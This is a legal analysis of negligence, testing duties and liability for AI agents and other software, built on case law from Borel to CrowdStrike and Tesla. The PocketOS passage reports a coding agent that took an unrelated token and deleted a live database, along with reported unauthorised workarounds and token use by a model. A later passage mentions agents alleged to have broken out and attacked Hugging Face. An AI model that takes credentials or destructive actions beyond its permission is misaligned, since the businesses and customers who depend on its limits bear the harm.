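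Long before AI agents, makers of dangerous products argued that they could not have known of a danger they had never tested for. The leading case rejecting this argument is *Borel v. Fibreboard*, which a federal appeals court decided under Texas law in 1973. Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation from the 1930s until 1968 and developed asbestosis, a lung disease. The insulation's makers said that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968.

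Researchers had published dozens of articles on asbestos and health before 1935, but apparently none of the asbestos manufacturers had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They must keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products as extensively as the danger warrants, without waiting for others to raise the alarm.

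An integrator would have trouble meeting that standard if it had not read the published safety reports on the model inside its agent. A firm selling an agent that orders medicines would also have to do more testing than a firm selling an agent that suggests recipes.

*Borel* was formally a case about missing warnings. The duty to test mattered because it established what the makers should have known, and therefore what they should have told workers. The jury found two of the makers not negligent but held them strictly liable for failing to warn, and the appeals court let both findings stand.

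### States that refuse a separate claim

Many courts have since held that a claimant must sue over a bad design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning, not over a failure to test alone. Bexis (2007), a lawyer who defends drug and device makers, traces the reasoning to *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle*, a 1989 decision by a federal court in Minnesota. The judge reasoned that a missing test cannot have hurt anyone if the product has a safe design, no manufacturing faults and a proper warning.

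Bexis lists similar rulings from Massachusetts, Florida, California, Iowa and elsewhere. Bexis is a defence lawyer and dismisses several older decisions as loose language, but later cases follow the same pattern. In *Schulze v. Ethicon, Inc* (District of Utah, April 2023), a woman sued over a pelvic mesh implant and included a separate claim for failure to test. The judge threw out that claim but allowed her to offer evidence about testing in support of her design and warning claims. He drew on a New York ruling, *Dupere v. Ethicon*, which also lets the manufacturer use its testing as a defence.

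Courts in Texas disagree about whether the separate claim exists, according to Yeary (2023), writing on the same defence lawyers' blog as Bexis.

For the household agent, the difference mostly affects how the claimant pleads the case. The claimant would allege that the agent was defectively designed because it paid for medicines without confirming the dose, then use the missing tests to show that the integrator should have known this was dangerous. General complaints about poor testing are unlikely to succeed. The judge in *Schulze* added that the claimant had not explained how the maker failed to test properly, what the standard of care required or how the failure injured her.

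In these rulings, the courts assumed that the defendant sold a product. If a court treats an agent as a service, the claimant may be able to plead careless testing directly. The point from *Kociemba* would still apply, because skipping a test harms people only through what the firm then releases.

A token effort may not be enough where testing matters. *Avoiding product liability claims* describes *International Harvester Co. v. Sharoff*, in which the court held a manufacturer liable after it had done only a visual inspection and a spot check. A few successful demonstrations of the household agent before launch would look like a similarly token effort.

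### Proving that the missing test mattered

Causation also limited the owner's responsibility in Carroll Towing. The absent bargee could not have prevented the barge from breaking loose, because the men handling the lines would have ignored him, so his absence did not count against the owner for the collision damage. It did count for the sinking, because he would have found the leak and called the tugs.

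A claimant who relies on a missing test must similarly argue that the test would have revealed the fault, that the firm would have responded by changing the design, adding a warning or delaying the launch, and that this response would have prevented the injury.

In *Baksic v. Ethicon*, another mesh case that Yeary describes, the claimant's experts testified that the maker had tested too little. She lost in 2023 because she could not show that more testing would have changed the outcome. More testing might have produced a more detailed warning, but the court had already found that a better warning would not have prevented her injury. She also had no evidence that testing would have led to a safer design in time for her surgery.

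Each step in the causal argument can be likely even when the whole argument is not. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a dosage test would have revealed the household agent's fault, an 80% chance that the integrator would then have fixed it, and a 75% chance that the fix would have stopped this particular order. Multiplying these gives a 48% chance that the test would have prevented the injury, just short of the more than 50% the claimant needs. A jury that considers each step separately may not combine the probabilities.

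Some courts have found such claims too speculative in principle. In *Valentine v. Baxter*, which Bexis quotes, a California appeals court refused to base liability on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done". That objection is weaker for software, because an expert may be able to run the missing dosage test on the old version of an agent in an afternoon, whereas nobody can go back and run a ten-year study of an implant before a patient's surgery. This works only if the firm has kept the model, its instructions and its tools as they were at release. Even then, the agent's random variation and changes to pharmacy websites could make the result hard to interpret.

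*Avoiding product liability claims* reports that most courts have found manufacturers liable where the court could point to a test that would have exposed the defect. It is uncertain whether the claimant has to identify that test.

A firm may also argue that it would have released the agent even if testing had revealed a serious problem. This defence is dangerous because the firm comes close to admitting that it was careless about releasing the product.

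### Whether software has a standard of care

The Hand formula assumes that people can say what a precaution would achieve. Choi doubts that software experts agree on this. He writes that long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have failed, leaving rival camps with little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. He sees some hope for AI because commercial developers use similar methods and form a fairly small community. But early standards are vague. For example, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks.

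Choi suggests that courts might judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of their profession. A developer who followed a respectable minority approach would not be negligent merely because most experts preferred another. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

Disagreement about the best method matters less when the precaution is simple. Software engineers may disagree about how to organise a test programme, but few would defend giving an agent a live bank account without first testing it on a fake one. The claimant needs to show only that the defendant skipped one worthwhile precaution, so courts can decide many cases without settling what good software development requires in full. Choi's doubt is strongest in closer cases, such as disputes over whether 100,000 trial orders were enough.

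Hawthorne asks about harm that reasonable care cannot eliminate. In the worked example, that harm is the two people a year who still take the wrong dose after the basic tests and the confirmation screen, and who have no negligence claim.

Negligence law does not compensate everyone who is injured. A driver who injures someone despite taking reasonable care, for example, is generally not liable. But reasonable care also covers the decision to release a product or let it act without approval. If testing cannot bring a grave risk down to a tolerable level, a prudent firm may have to remove the ability that creates the risk, such as an agent's power to order medicines. Negligence law would still leave people uncompensated when they are injured by a carefully tested agent whose benefits justify its risks.

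Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, partly because it accounts better for benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for all the harm without being able to charge for all the benefits. He would still make negligence easier to prove when an AI model malfunctions. If the model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, he would let the claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

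A double-strength order could well meet that test. The integrator would then have to use its testing record to persuade the jury that it had been careful, and it could still win if the record was good. Ramakrishnan's proposal therefore helps claimants who cannot find out what went wrong inside the firm, but it does not fully answer Hawthorne. For risks that tort law handles badly, he wants regulation before release.

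English judges similarly weigh the likelihood of harm, its gravity and the cost of precautions, though usually without a formula. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not liable to a woman struck by a ball on the road outside its ground, because balls so rarely went that far. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law treats new technology, consulted on a draft statement about AI harms in early 2026. The draft treats AI as having no legal personality, so liability falls on people and companies under ordinary principles, including negligence.

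### PocketOS: four firms and one deletion

Deciding how much testing was reasonable is harder when several firms contributed to an accident. The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is a good example because the people involved described it in detail.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, gave this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It hit a problem with its login credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

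The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also had permission to delete data. The agent used it to delete the live database with one request, which took nine seconds. PocketOS's most recent usable backup seemed to be three months old, so the next morning car-rental firms had no record of bookings for the customers at their counters.

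Crane wrote his post before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after Railway had recovered the data from its disaster backups. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Railway supplied a service that the agent used, as a pharmacy does for the household agent, so it does not fit the usual division into developer, integrator and deployer. Each of the four firms could have tested a different part of the system.

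| Firm | Role | A test within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | Does the model take credentials that nobody gave it, or delete things without permission? |
| Cursor | Integrator | Do the agent's safeguards hold when a working token lies in a nearby file? |
| PocketOS | Deployer | What can each token do, and can the company restore its data from a backup? |
| Railway | Outside supplier | Can a single automated request permanently destroy a customer's data? |

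Anthropic had looked for this problem and found signs of it. During internal use before release, Claude Opus 4.6 once found a misplaced GitHub token that it had identified as another user's, and used it without asking. In another case, it destroyed a user's existing code changes. The company also ran more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes, and found the model more cautious than its predecessor. That comparison does not show that the remaining risk was acceptable. A claimant would have to argue that Anthropic should have done more about what it found, since it would be hard to show that the company failed to test for the danger.

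Anthropic also put integrators on notice in February, when it reported in its system card that the model kept using unauthorised workarounds in some computer-use tests even when its instructions discouraged them. An integrator that relied on written instructions alone therefore had reason to check whether those instructions worked.

According to Crane, that is where Cursor's safeguards failed. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. But the rule as quoted covers commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and the agent had sent its request to a cloud provider. A test with a fake company, a stray token and a disposable database could have shown whether the agent applied the rule more broadly. The agent's answer, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model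 can produce a plausible explanation after the fact even if it is inaccurate.

PocketOS also had tests to run, such as restoring its data from a backup, which would probably have revealed that its ordinary backups were on the same volume as the database. Crane acknowledges that Railway's documentation disclosed this. There is more dispute about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that he had no warning of what this one could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process did not make it obvious which to choose. They limited access to a workspace or project, whereas Crane wanted limits on particular actions, such as deletion.

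The easiest precaution may have been for Railway to give customers who deleted data through its programming interface the same 48 hours to change their mind that it gave those who used its website. Instead, requests through the interface took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface and lost production data. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent and had no grace period. So the company knew of the danger, even if it had not considered that an AI agent might trigger it.

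Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to its API within days of the PocketOS incident. That suggests the burden of taking this precaution (B) was low, although American courts generally do not let claimants use a later fix to prove earlier negligence. Railway could respond that other customers' automated scripts relied on immediate deletion and that its documentation warned of the consequences.

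No court has ruled on any of this. A negligence claim would face other problems, including the recovery of the data, the contracts between the firms and the rule against damages for purely financial losses.

### Dividing the work and the loss

The court in Carroll Towing divided the cost of the sinking equally among the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug, so the barge's owner bore a third of its own loss. Similarly, if a court found PocketOS careless about its token or its backups, it would probably reduce what PocketOS could recover from the others.

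Injured outsiders may not need to work out each firm's share of responsibility. In *Borel*, the court held several asbestos makers liable for the whole injury because nobody could show how much of the disease each exposure had caused. Many states have since limited this rule, so a claimant may recover from each firm only its own share, and may be unable to collect the share of a bankrupt firm.

Scholars have begun to propose ways of tracing fault through an agent's actions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) separates cases in which the agent drifted from its task, the user employed it purely as a tool, or the two planned together. The PocketOS incident looks like drift, since nobody asked the agent to delete anything. That helps in deciding whether to blame the user, but not in dividing fault among the three other firms involved. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a graph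 of the people, organisations and AI systems that contributed to a harm, and would use the system's safety features as evidence of how careful its makers were. Such a graph would be useful for PocketOS, though a court would still have to decide how much each firm should have spent on its part.

The integrator would have to do most of the testing for the household agent's wrong dose, because only the integrator has the complete agent, with its tools and permissions. The developer can check whether its model confuses similar numbers, but it does not know which pharmacies the agent will use or whether the user will see a confirmation screen. A private user cannot build a mock pharmacy, and reasonable care from that user probably means little more than reading the screen before approving an order. A clinic that deployed the agent for 500 patients would have to do more, such as testing the agent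 with the medicines the clinic prescribes.

The developer should tell the integrator what it learns about the model. If it knows that the model confuses 5 mg and 10 mg tablets but doesn't say so, the integrator may test the wrong things. But telling the integrator may not be enough. *Borel* held that a maker's warning must be reasonably likely to reach the people at risk, and that having another firm between them and the maker does not by itself end the maker's duty.

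## What courts in software cases have said about testing

No court has yet ruled on an AI agent's testing, so the closest guidance comes from cases about other software. The five that matter most are one about a security update, two about cars and two about chatbots.

These five cases carry different weight. A complaint contains only what the claimant alleges. A judge who refuses to dismiss it has assumed those allegations are true and decided only that they would amount to a valid claim. A jury verdict settles the facts of one dispute, but juries rarely give reasons, and other courts don't have to follow the verdict. An appeal court's ruling binds the courts below it, but none of the five cases seems to have produced one yet.

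| Case | What went wrong | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| *Delta v. CrowdStrike* | A security update crashed an airline's computers | A judge let most of the claims proceed in 2025 |
| *Bookout v. Toyota* | A car sped up and crashed | Jury verdict in 2013, then a settlement |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | A car on Autopilot hit two people | Jury verdict in 2025, now on appeal |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A boy died by suicide after using a chatbot | A judge let product claims proceed in 2025, then a settlement |
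| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A boy died by suicide after using a chatbot | No known ruling on the testing |

### The file that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. To keep up with new attacks, the company often sends Falcon small files of rules for detecting them. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to the complaint that Delta Air Lines (2024) filed in Georgia. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and says its out-of-pocket losses exceeded $500 million.

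According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault was that a type of rule introduced that February had 21 fields, but the program applying the rules received only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the program never looked up the missing value. One of the new rules sent out on 19 July required a specific match in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

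CrowdStrike had done a fair amount of testing. It had run 12 automated test cases on every supported version of Windows, stress-tested the new type of rule, and sent out several earlier rules without trouble. But all 12 cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program checked the new file, but it was written on the mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike neither ran the new rules in the part of Falcon that would use them nor released them in stages.

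Delta alleges that if CrowdStrike had tried the file on even one computer, that computer would have crashed. CrowdStrike's own explanation supports this, since the crash came the next time Windows reported a certain kind of event to Falcon. This allegation is much stronger than Delta's claim that the update was "untested", which is too broad.

The two companies also disagree about what Microsoft's certification covered. Microsoft had certified Falcon with the rule files current at the time, and CrowdStrike sent out later files without a new certification. CrowdStrike calls those files configuration data, not code, while Delta says they changed how a certified program behaved. An integrator that tests the household agent in March and rewrites the agent's instructions in June faces the same problem, because the testing record no longer describes the agent customers use.

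Delta also alleges that CrowdStrike had warning from two earlier incidents. A CrowdStrike update had caused similar trouble on Linux computers a few months before the outage. CrowdStrike's chief executive was also chief technology officer at McAfee in 2010, when a McAfee antivirus update sent Windows machines around the world into a loop of restarts.

### Gross negligence and the contract

Proving ordinary negligence might not have gained Delta much. Its contract limited CrowdStrike's liability and excluded indirect and consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to cap any award in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

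Gross negligence is a far more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. Definitions vary by state. Georgia's statute describes it as the absence of even slight diligence, which is the care that anyone with common sense, however inattentive, would take. Many courts refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence. Delta's lawyers also argued in an August 2024 letter that this contract's cap did not apply to gross negligence.

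On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court allowed the gross negligence claim to proceed, pointing to the allegation about testing on one computer. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, she also cited a public remark by CrowdStrike's president, made while accepting a "Most Epic Fail" award at a hacking conference, that the company had done something "horribly wrong". Delta's computer trespass claim also survived, because Delta says it had turned automatic updates off. The judge narrowed the fraud claim. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, so the case will not decide whether Falcon is a product.

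The ruling lets Delta sue but doesn't decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge as reading the allegations "under the indulgent standards applicable to a motion to dismiss". CrowdStrike can still argue at trial that 12 test cases, a stress test and several uneventful releases show at least slight care. Delta will answer that none of them used the file CrowdStrike sent. A jury could reasonably accept either argument, and it might find CrowdStrike negligent but not grossly negligent.

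It is also unclear how much Delta could recover. Georgia generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses that arise from a contract. Delta argues that CrowdStrike also broke duties that exist independently of the contract, according to TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge*. The judge let the tort claims continue, but CRN reports that she was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for damages beyond the contract's limits. CrowdStrike also blames Delta for prolonging the disruption by running outdated systems and turning down help. CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the period to 30 April 2026 describes the case as still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

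Gross negligence could matter as much to the household agent's user, who lost money to a fraudster. If the integrator's terms capped its liability at a year's subscription, or $240, and it never tested the agent with a forged invoice before launch, the user could make an argument much like Delta's.

That argument works only for faults that show up often. CrowdStrike's file would have crashed practically any machine that used it. An agent that pays half the forged invoices it receives would pass a single test half the time, but ten tests in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that orders the wrong dose once in 200,000 orders would pass almost any quick test, so the claimant couldn't say that one would have caught the fault.

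### Reading Toyota's source code

In *Bookout v. Toyota*, the plaintiffs' experts criticized how Toyota built its software, though they could not point to a single missed test. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when the car sped up and crashed. She was badly hurt and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family blamed the throttle-control software, while Toyota blamed Bookout.

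Michael Barr, a software engineer, examined Toyota's source code for the claimants. He testified that if one task in the software stopped working, the throttle could stay open without the car's fail-safes detecting the failure. He also measured the number of possible paths through each function, and considered the function that set the throttle angle untestable because it had so many. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised Toyota's development practices and testified that the software had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change. Safety engineers try to have almost none, because they make it very hard to work out what changed a value and when.

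Neither expert could prove that the software had failed in Bookout's car, because a failure of this kind would have left no trace. NASA engineers who studied Toyota's electronics for the US government reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause of unintended acceleration but could not rule one out. Barr replied that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory was protected against errors.

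In October 2013, the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for others. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. No one appealed, and no other court has to follow the verdict, but it suggests that evidence of careless development can help persuade a jury about causation when nobody can reproduce the failure.

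An expert would have to examine an AI agent somewhat differently, because no line of code in a neural network explains why the agent chose the 10 mg tablets. The expert would have to look at what the integrator wrote, such as the agent's instructions, permissions and confirmation steps, and at how the integrator tested them.

### Autopilot on the wrong kind of road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

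Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering feature as meant for highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it on other roads. The claimants argued that this was a design defect and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the US government, had raised the issue in 2017, when it recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

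In August 2025, a federal jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to her boyfriend, and $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

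Tesla maintained that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", Carscoops reported. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies filed a brief urging the court not to impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). If the court agrees, firms will find it easier to defend leaving out a safeguard that their competitors also lack.

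For now, the verdict is a warning to firms that state a limit in the manual but let the product operate outside it. Suppose the household agent's terms prohibit it from ordering medicines for children, but it places such orders anyway. The integrator could blame the parent who asked, and a jury might agree that the parent was mostly at fault, but even a third of the damages could be a very large sum for the integrator. The integrator should therefore test how the agent behaves when people use it in ways its terms forbid, at least where that use is easy to predict.

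### Services, speech and disclaimers

Older software cases were less favorable to claimants. One obstacle was doubt about whether software counts as a product, since courts have typically viewed it as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

Courts have also declined to treat ideas and words as products. The Dispatch cites lawsuits over the video game Mortal Kombat and the roleplaying game Dungeons & Dragons, which failed because the claims concerned the games' content. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had become gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It suggested that software that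 fails to work as designed might resemble the charts. An AI agent that orders medicines is much more like a chart than an encyclopedia.

Licence terms can defeat even a strong claim. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor used Timberline's program to prepare a bid that came out $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the software licence, which limited the contractor's remedy. Such terms give less protection against personal injury claims, and they generally do not bind people who never agreed to them.

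More recent courts have asked which part of the software caused the harm. The Dispatch explains that courts in lawsuits over Lyft and Grindr separated an app's design from the content it carried. A federal judge did the same in 2023 in litigation over social media addiction. In *ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part*, the judge considered each allegedly defective feature separately, rejecting the "all or nothing" approach of deciding whether the platforms as a whole were products, which the platforms had wanted.

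A federal court in Florida applied similar reasoning to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's app to talk to chatbots that play characters. On 21 May 2025, the court held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge's explanation that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

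The judge also said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis of that question cursory. An appeal might have resolved the question, but Character Technologies and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle with the family in January 2026.

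*Garcia* is one trial judge's decision at an early stage, so Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) is too confident in saying it confirms that courts are extending this approach to AI systems. Still, the distinction favours people injured by agents. The wrong dose came from an order the agent placed, and the claimant can blame the missing confirmation screen without objecting to anything the agent wrote. The integrator could still argue that it sells a subscription service.

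### A week of testing instead of months

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* pleads strict product liability and negligence, each based on defective design and failure to warn.

The family alleges that OpenAI rushed the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that the company did a week of testing instead of months because it wanted to beat Google's Gemini. He also says that shortly before the launch, OpenAI changed its rules to tell the model both not to end a conversation and not to encourage self-harm, which he calls contradictory. If OpenAI did change the rules that late, it had a good reason to test more.

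Other families have since repeated the allegation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled the safety team. They also quote an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe. Repeating the allegation in several complaints does not make the evidence for it stronger. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death, and its response to the lawsuit blamed misuse of ChatGPT.

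A short schedule does not by itself prove negligence. A firm might fit a lot of testing into a week by using more staff and computers, or it might spend months on the wrong tests. The Raines would also have to show what a longer programme would have found. They may be able to, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Testers could have looked for that problem before the release, although the 2025 statement does not prove that OpenAI knew about it in May 2024.

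### The first suits over agents

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion concern the actions of agents rather than statements by a chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's case concerns an alleged attack by 700 agents. If the plaintiffs can prove that OpenAI knew, the dispute will be more about why it did not act on that knowledge than about whether more testing would have revealed the danger.

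Neither plaintiff is the company the agents attacked, although PYMNTS points out that a hacked company normally pays for its own cleanup. Experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect AI firms sued over breaches to argue that the harm was unintentional and that they took reasonable measures against it. A testing record would be central to the second argument.

There is no sign of a lawsuit over the deletion of PocketOS's database either, even though the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). It is even harder to divide responsibility among several firms when a business builds its agent on an open model that someone else hosts, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Some of these disputes may also end in private settlements or arbitration,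 which set no precedent.

### Skipped tests, ignored warnings and rushed launches

Claimants in these cases tend to rely on a cheap test that the firm skipped, a warning that it ignored or a launch date that it put ahead of testing. A jury can understand such facts without knowing much about software. They also make the cost side of the Hand formula easy to assess, since trying a file on one computer would have cost CrowdStrike very little.

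In Delta's lawsuit, a judge accepted that skipping an easy test can amount to gross negligence, but Delta still has to prove its allegations. The evidence on ignored warnings is a little stronger because the *Benavides* jury heard a full trial, although nobody can tell from the verdict which evidence persuaded the jury. Nobody has yet proved in court that OpenAI put its schedule ahead of its tests.

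*Bookout* fits this pattern poorly. The problems that Barr and Koopman described were spread throughout Toyota's software, and fixing them would have taken far more than one extra test. A firm that has run every obvious test can therefore still lose if its product is badly built.

Other defendants have won despite unhelpful evidence where the cause of the harm was in doubt. In a California trial in 2023, the claimants said that Autopilot had steered a Tesla Model 3 off a highway, killing its owner, Micah Lee. They showed the jury an internal Tesla analysis from 2017 that identified an incorrect steering command as a potential problem. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect.

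Passengers whose flights were delayed or cancelled in July 2024 also sued CrowdStrike for negligence over the same faulty file. A federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because a federal law, the Airline Deregulation Act, overrides state-law claims related to airline services. In a statement on the ruling, CrowdStrike (2025) quoted the court as holding that the Act applied even though the defendant was a software company and not an airline. The Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Neither court decided whether CrowdStrike should have tried the file on one computer first.

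## How industry custom, technical standards and safe harbours count

Suppose the household agent's integrator never tested the agent in a mock pharmacy. At trial, the company might argue that its competitors skip that test too, that it followed a recognised technical standard, that no statute required the test, or that a statute shields it from the claim. Courts give these four arguments very different weight, though firms tend to describe them all as "compliance".

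Industry custom, meaning what firms in an industry do, is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that the whole industry was careless. A voluntary standard recommended by a recognised body is also only evidence, though it may persuade a jury more if engineers from many organisations agreed on it. A firm that breaks a statutory duty can be found careless for that reason alone, but complying with the duty is rarely enough to prove that it took care. A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it followed a named standard or process. This is by far the strongest argument a firm can make, but AI firms can seldom use it.

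### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. Government forecasters broadcast weather reports by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater after getting that morning's report. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* kept going because the radios on board did not work.

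The radios belonged to the tugs' masters, who treated them partly as toys. Only one towing line supplied sets to its tugs, so the owner could argue that it had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, rejected that excuse in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Prudence usually matches common practice, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts "must in the end say what is required". A suitable radio cost little and worked reasonably well if maintained. Causation was also easy to show, because the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter had he heard the evening forecast.

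Strictly, the court held the tugs unseaworthy, but judges have cited the opinion in negligence cases ever since. Judges and others often remember it as condemning a universal custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes going without a radio as common practice. But Hand found "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and some did not, so his remark about a whole calling went further than the case required.

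The narrower ruling may be more useful to claimants. Hand said that when some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. If one maker of household agents tests in a mock pharmacy, its rivals will struggle to argue that the test is excessive. But one firm's caution does not bind the others, because the test must still be worth its cost, as the radio was. An integrator whose engineers keep a few half-maintained tests on their own laptops is in much the same position as a tug owner whose master carried his own broken radio.

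OpenAI's reply to California, that every major lab has the same problem, is therefore relevant but not a complete answer.

### The eye test that doctors did not give

Courts usually defer more to custom in medicine than in other fields. A doctor who does what competent colleagues do is generally not negligent, though Helling v. Carey is the famous exception.

Helling saw two ophthalmologists for years about her contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma that had already destroyed most of her sight. One of the doctors thought she had probably had it for at least ten years. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease, compared with 2 or 3 in 100 older patients.

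The doctors won at trial, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). It held them negligent as a matter of law and left only the damages for a new trial. The court reasoned that the test was simple, cheap, harmless and reliable, and that an undetected case of the disease could blind the patient.

The court did not calculate the cost of testing everyone. At a hypothetical $10 per test, doctors would spend $250,000 to find one patient in 25,000, before paying for repeat tests and follow-up on false alarms. That may be worth spending to save someone's sight, but a court using the Hand formula would have considered whether it was. Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about calling the doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the ruling came close to strict liability. Few courts have followed the ruling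 in cases against doctors.

For agents, the case is a better guide to whether reasonable care requires cheap tests for common faults, such as paying forged invoices, than to whether it requires searching for an error that occurs once in 200,000 orders.

Choi suggests that courts judge AI developers by their profession's customs, as they judge doctors, which would make *Helling* the exception for AI as well. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, doubt that courts will adopt this approach. AI engineers, unlike doctors, don't belong to a profession that requires a licence they can lose. Custom also deserves respect mainly because it reflects long experience, and there is very little experience behind a practice that a few companies adopted last year.

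### Breaking a safety law, and obeying one

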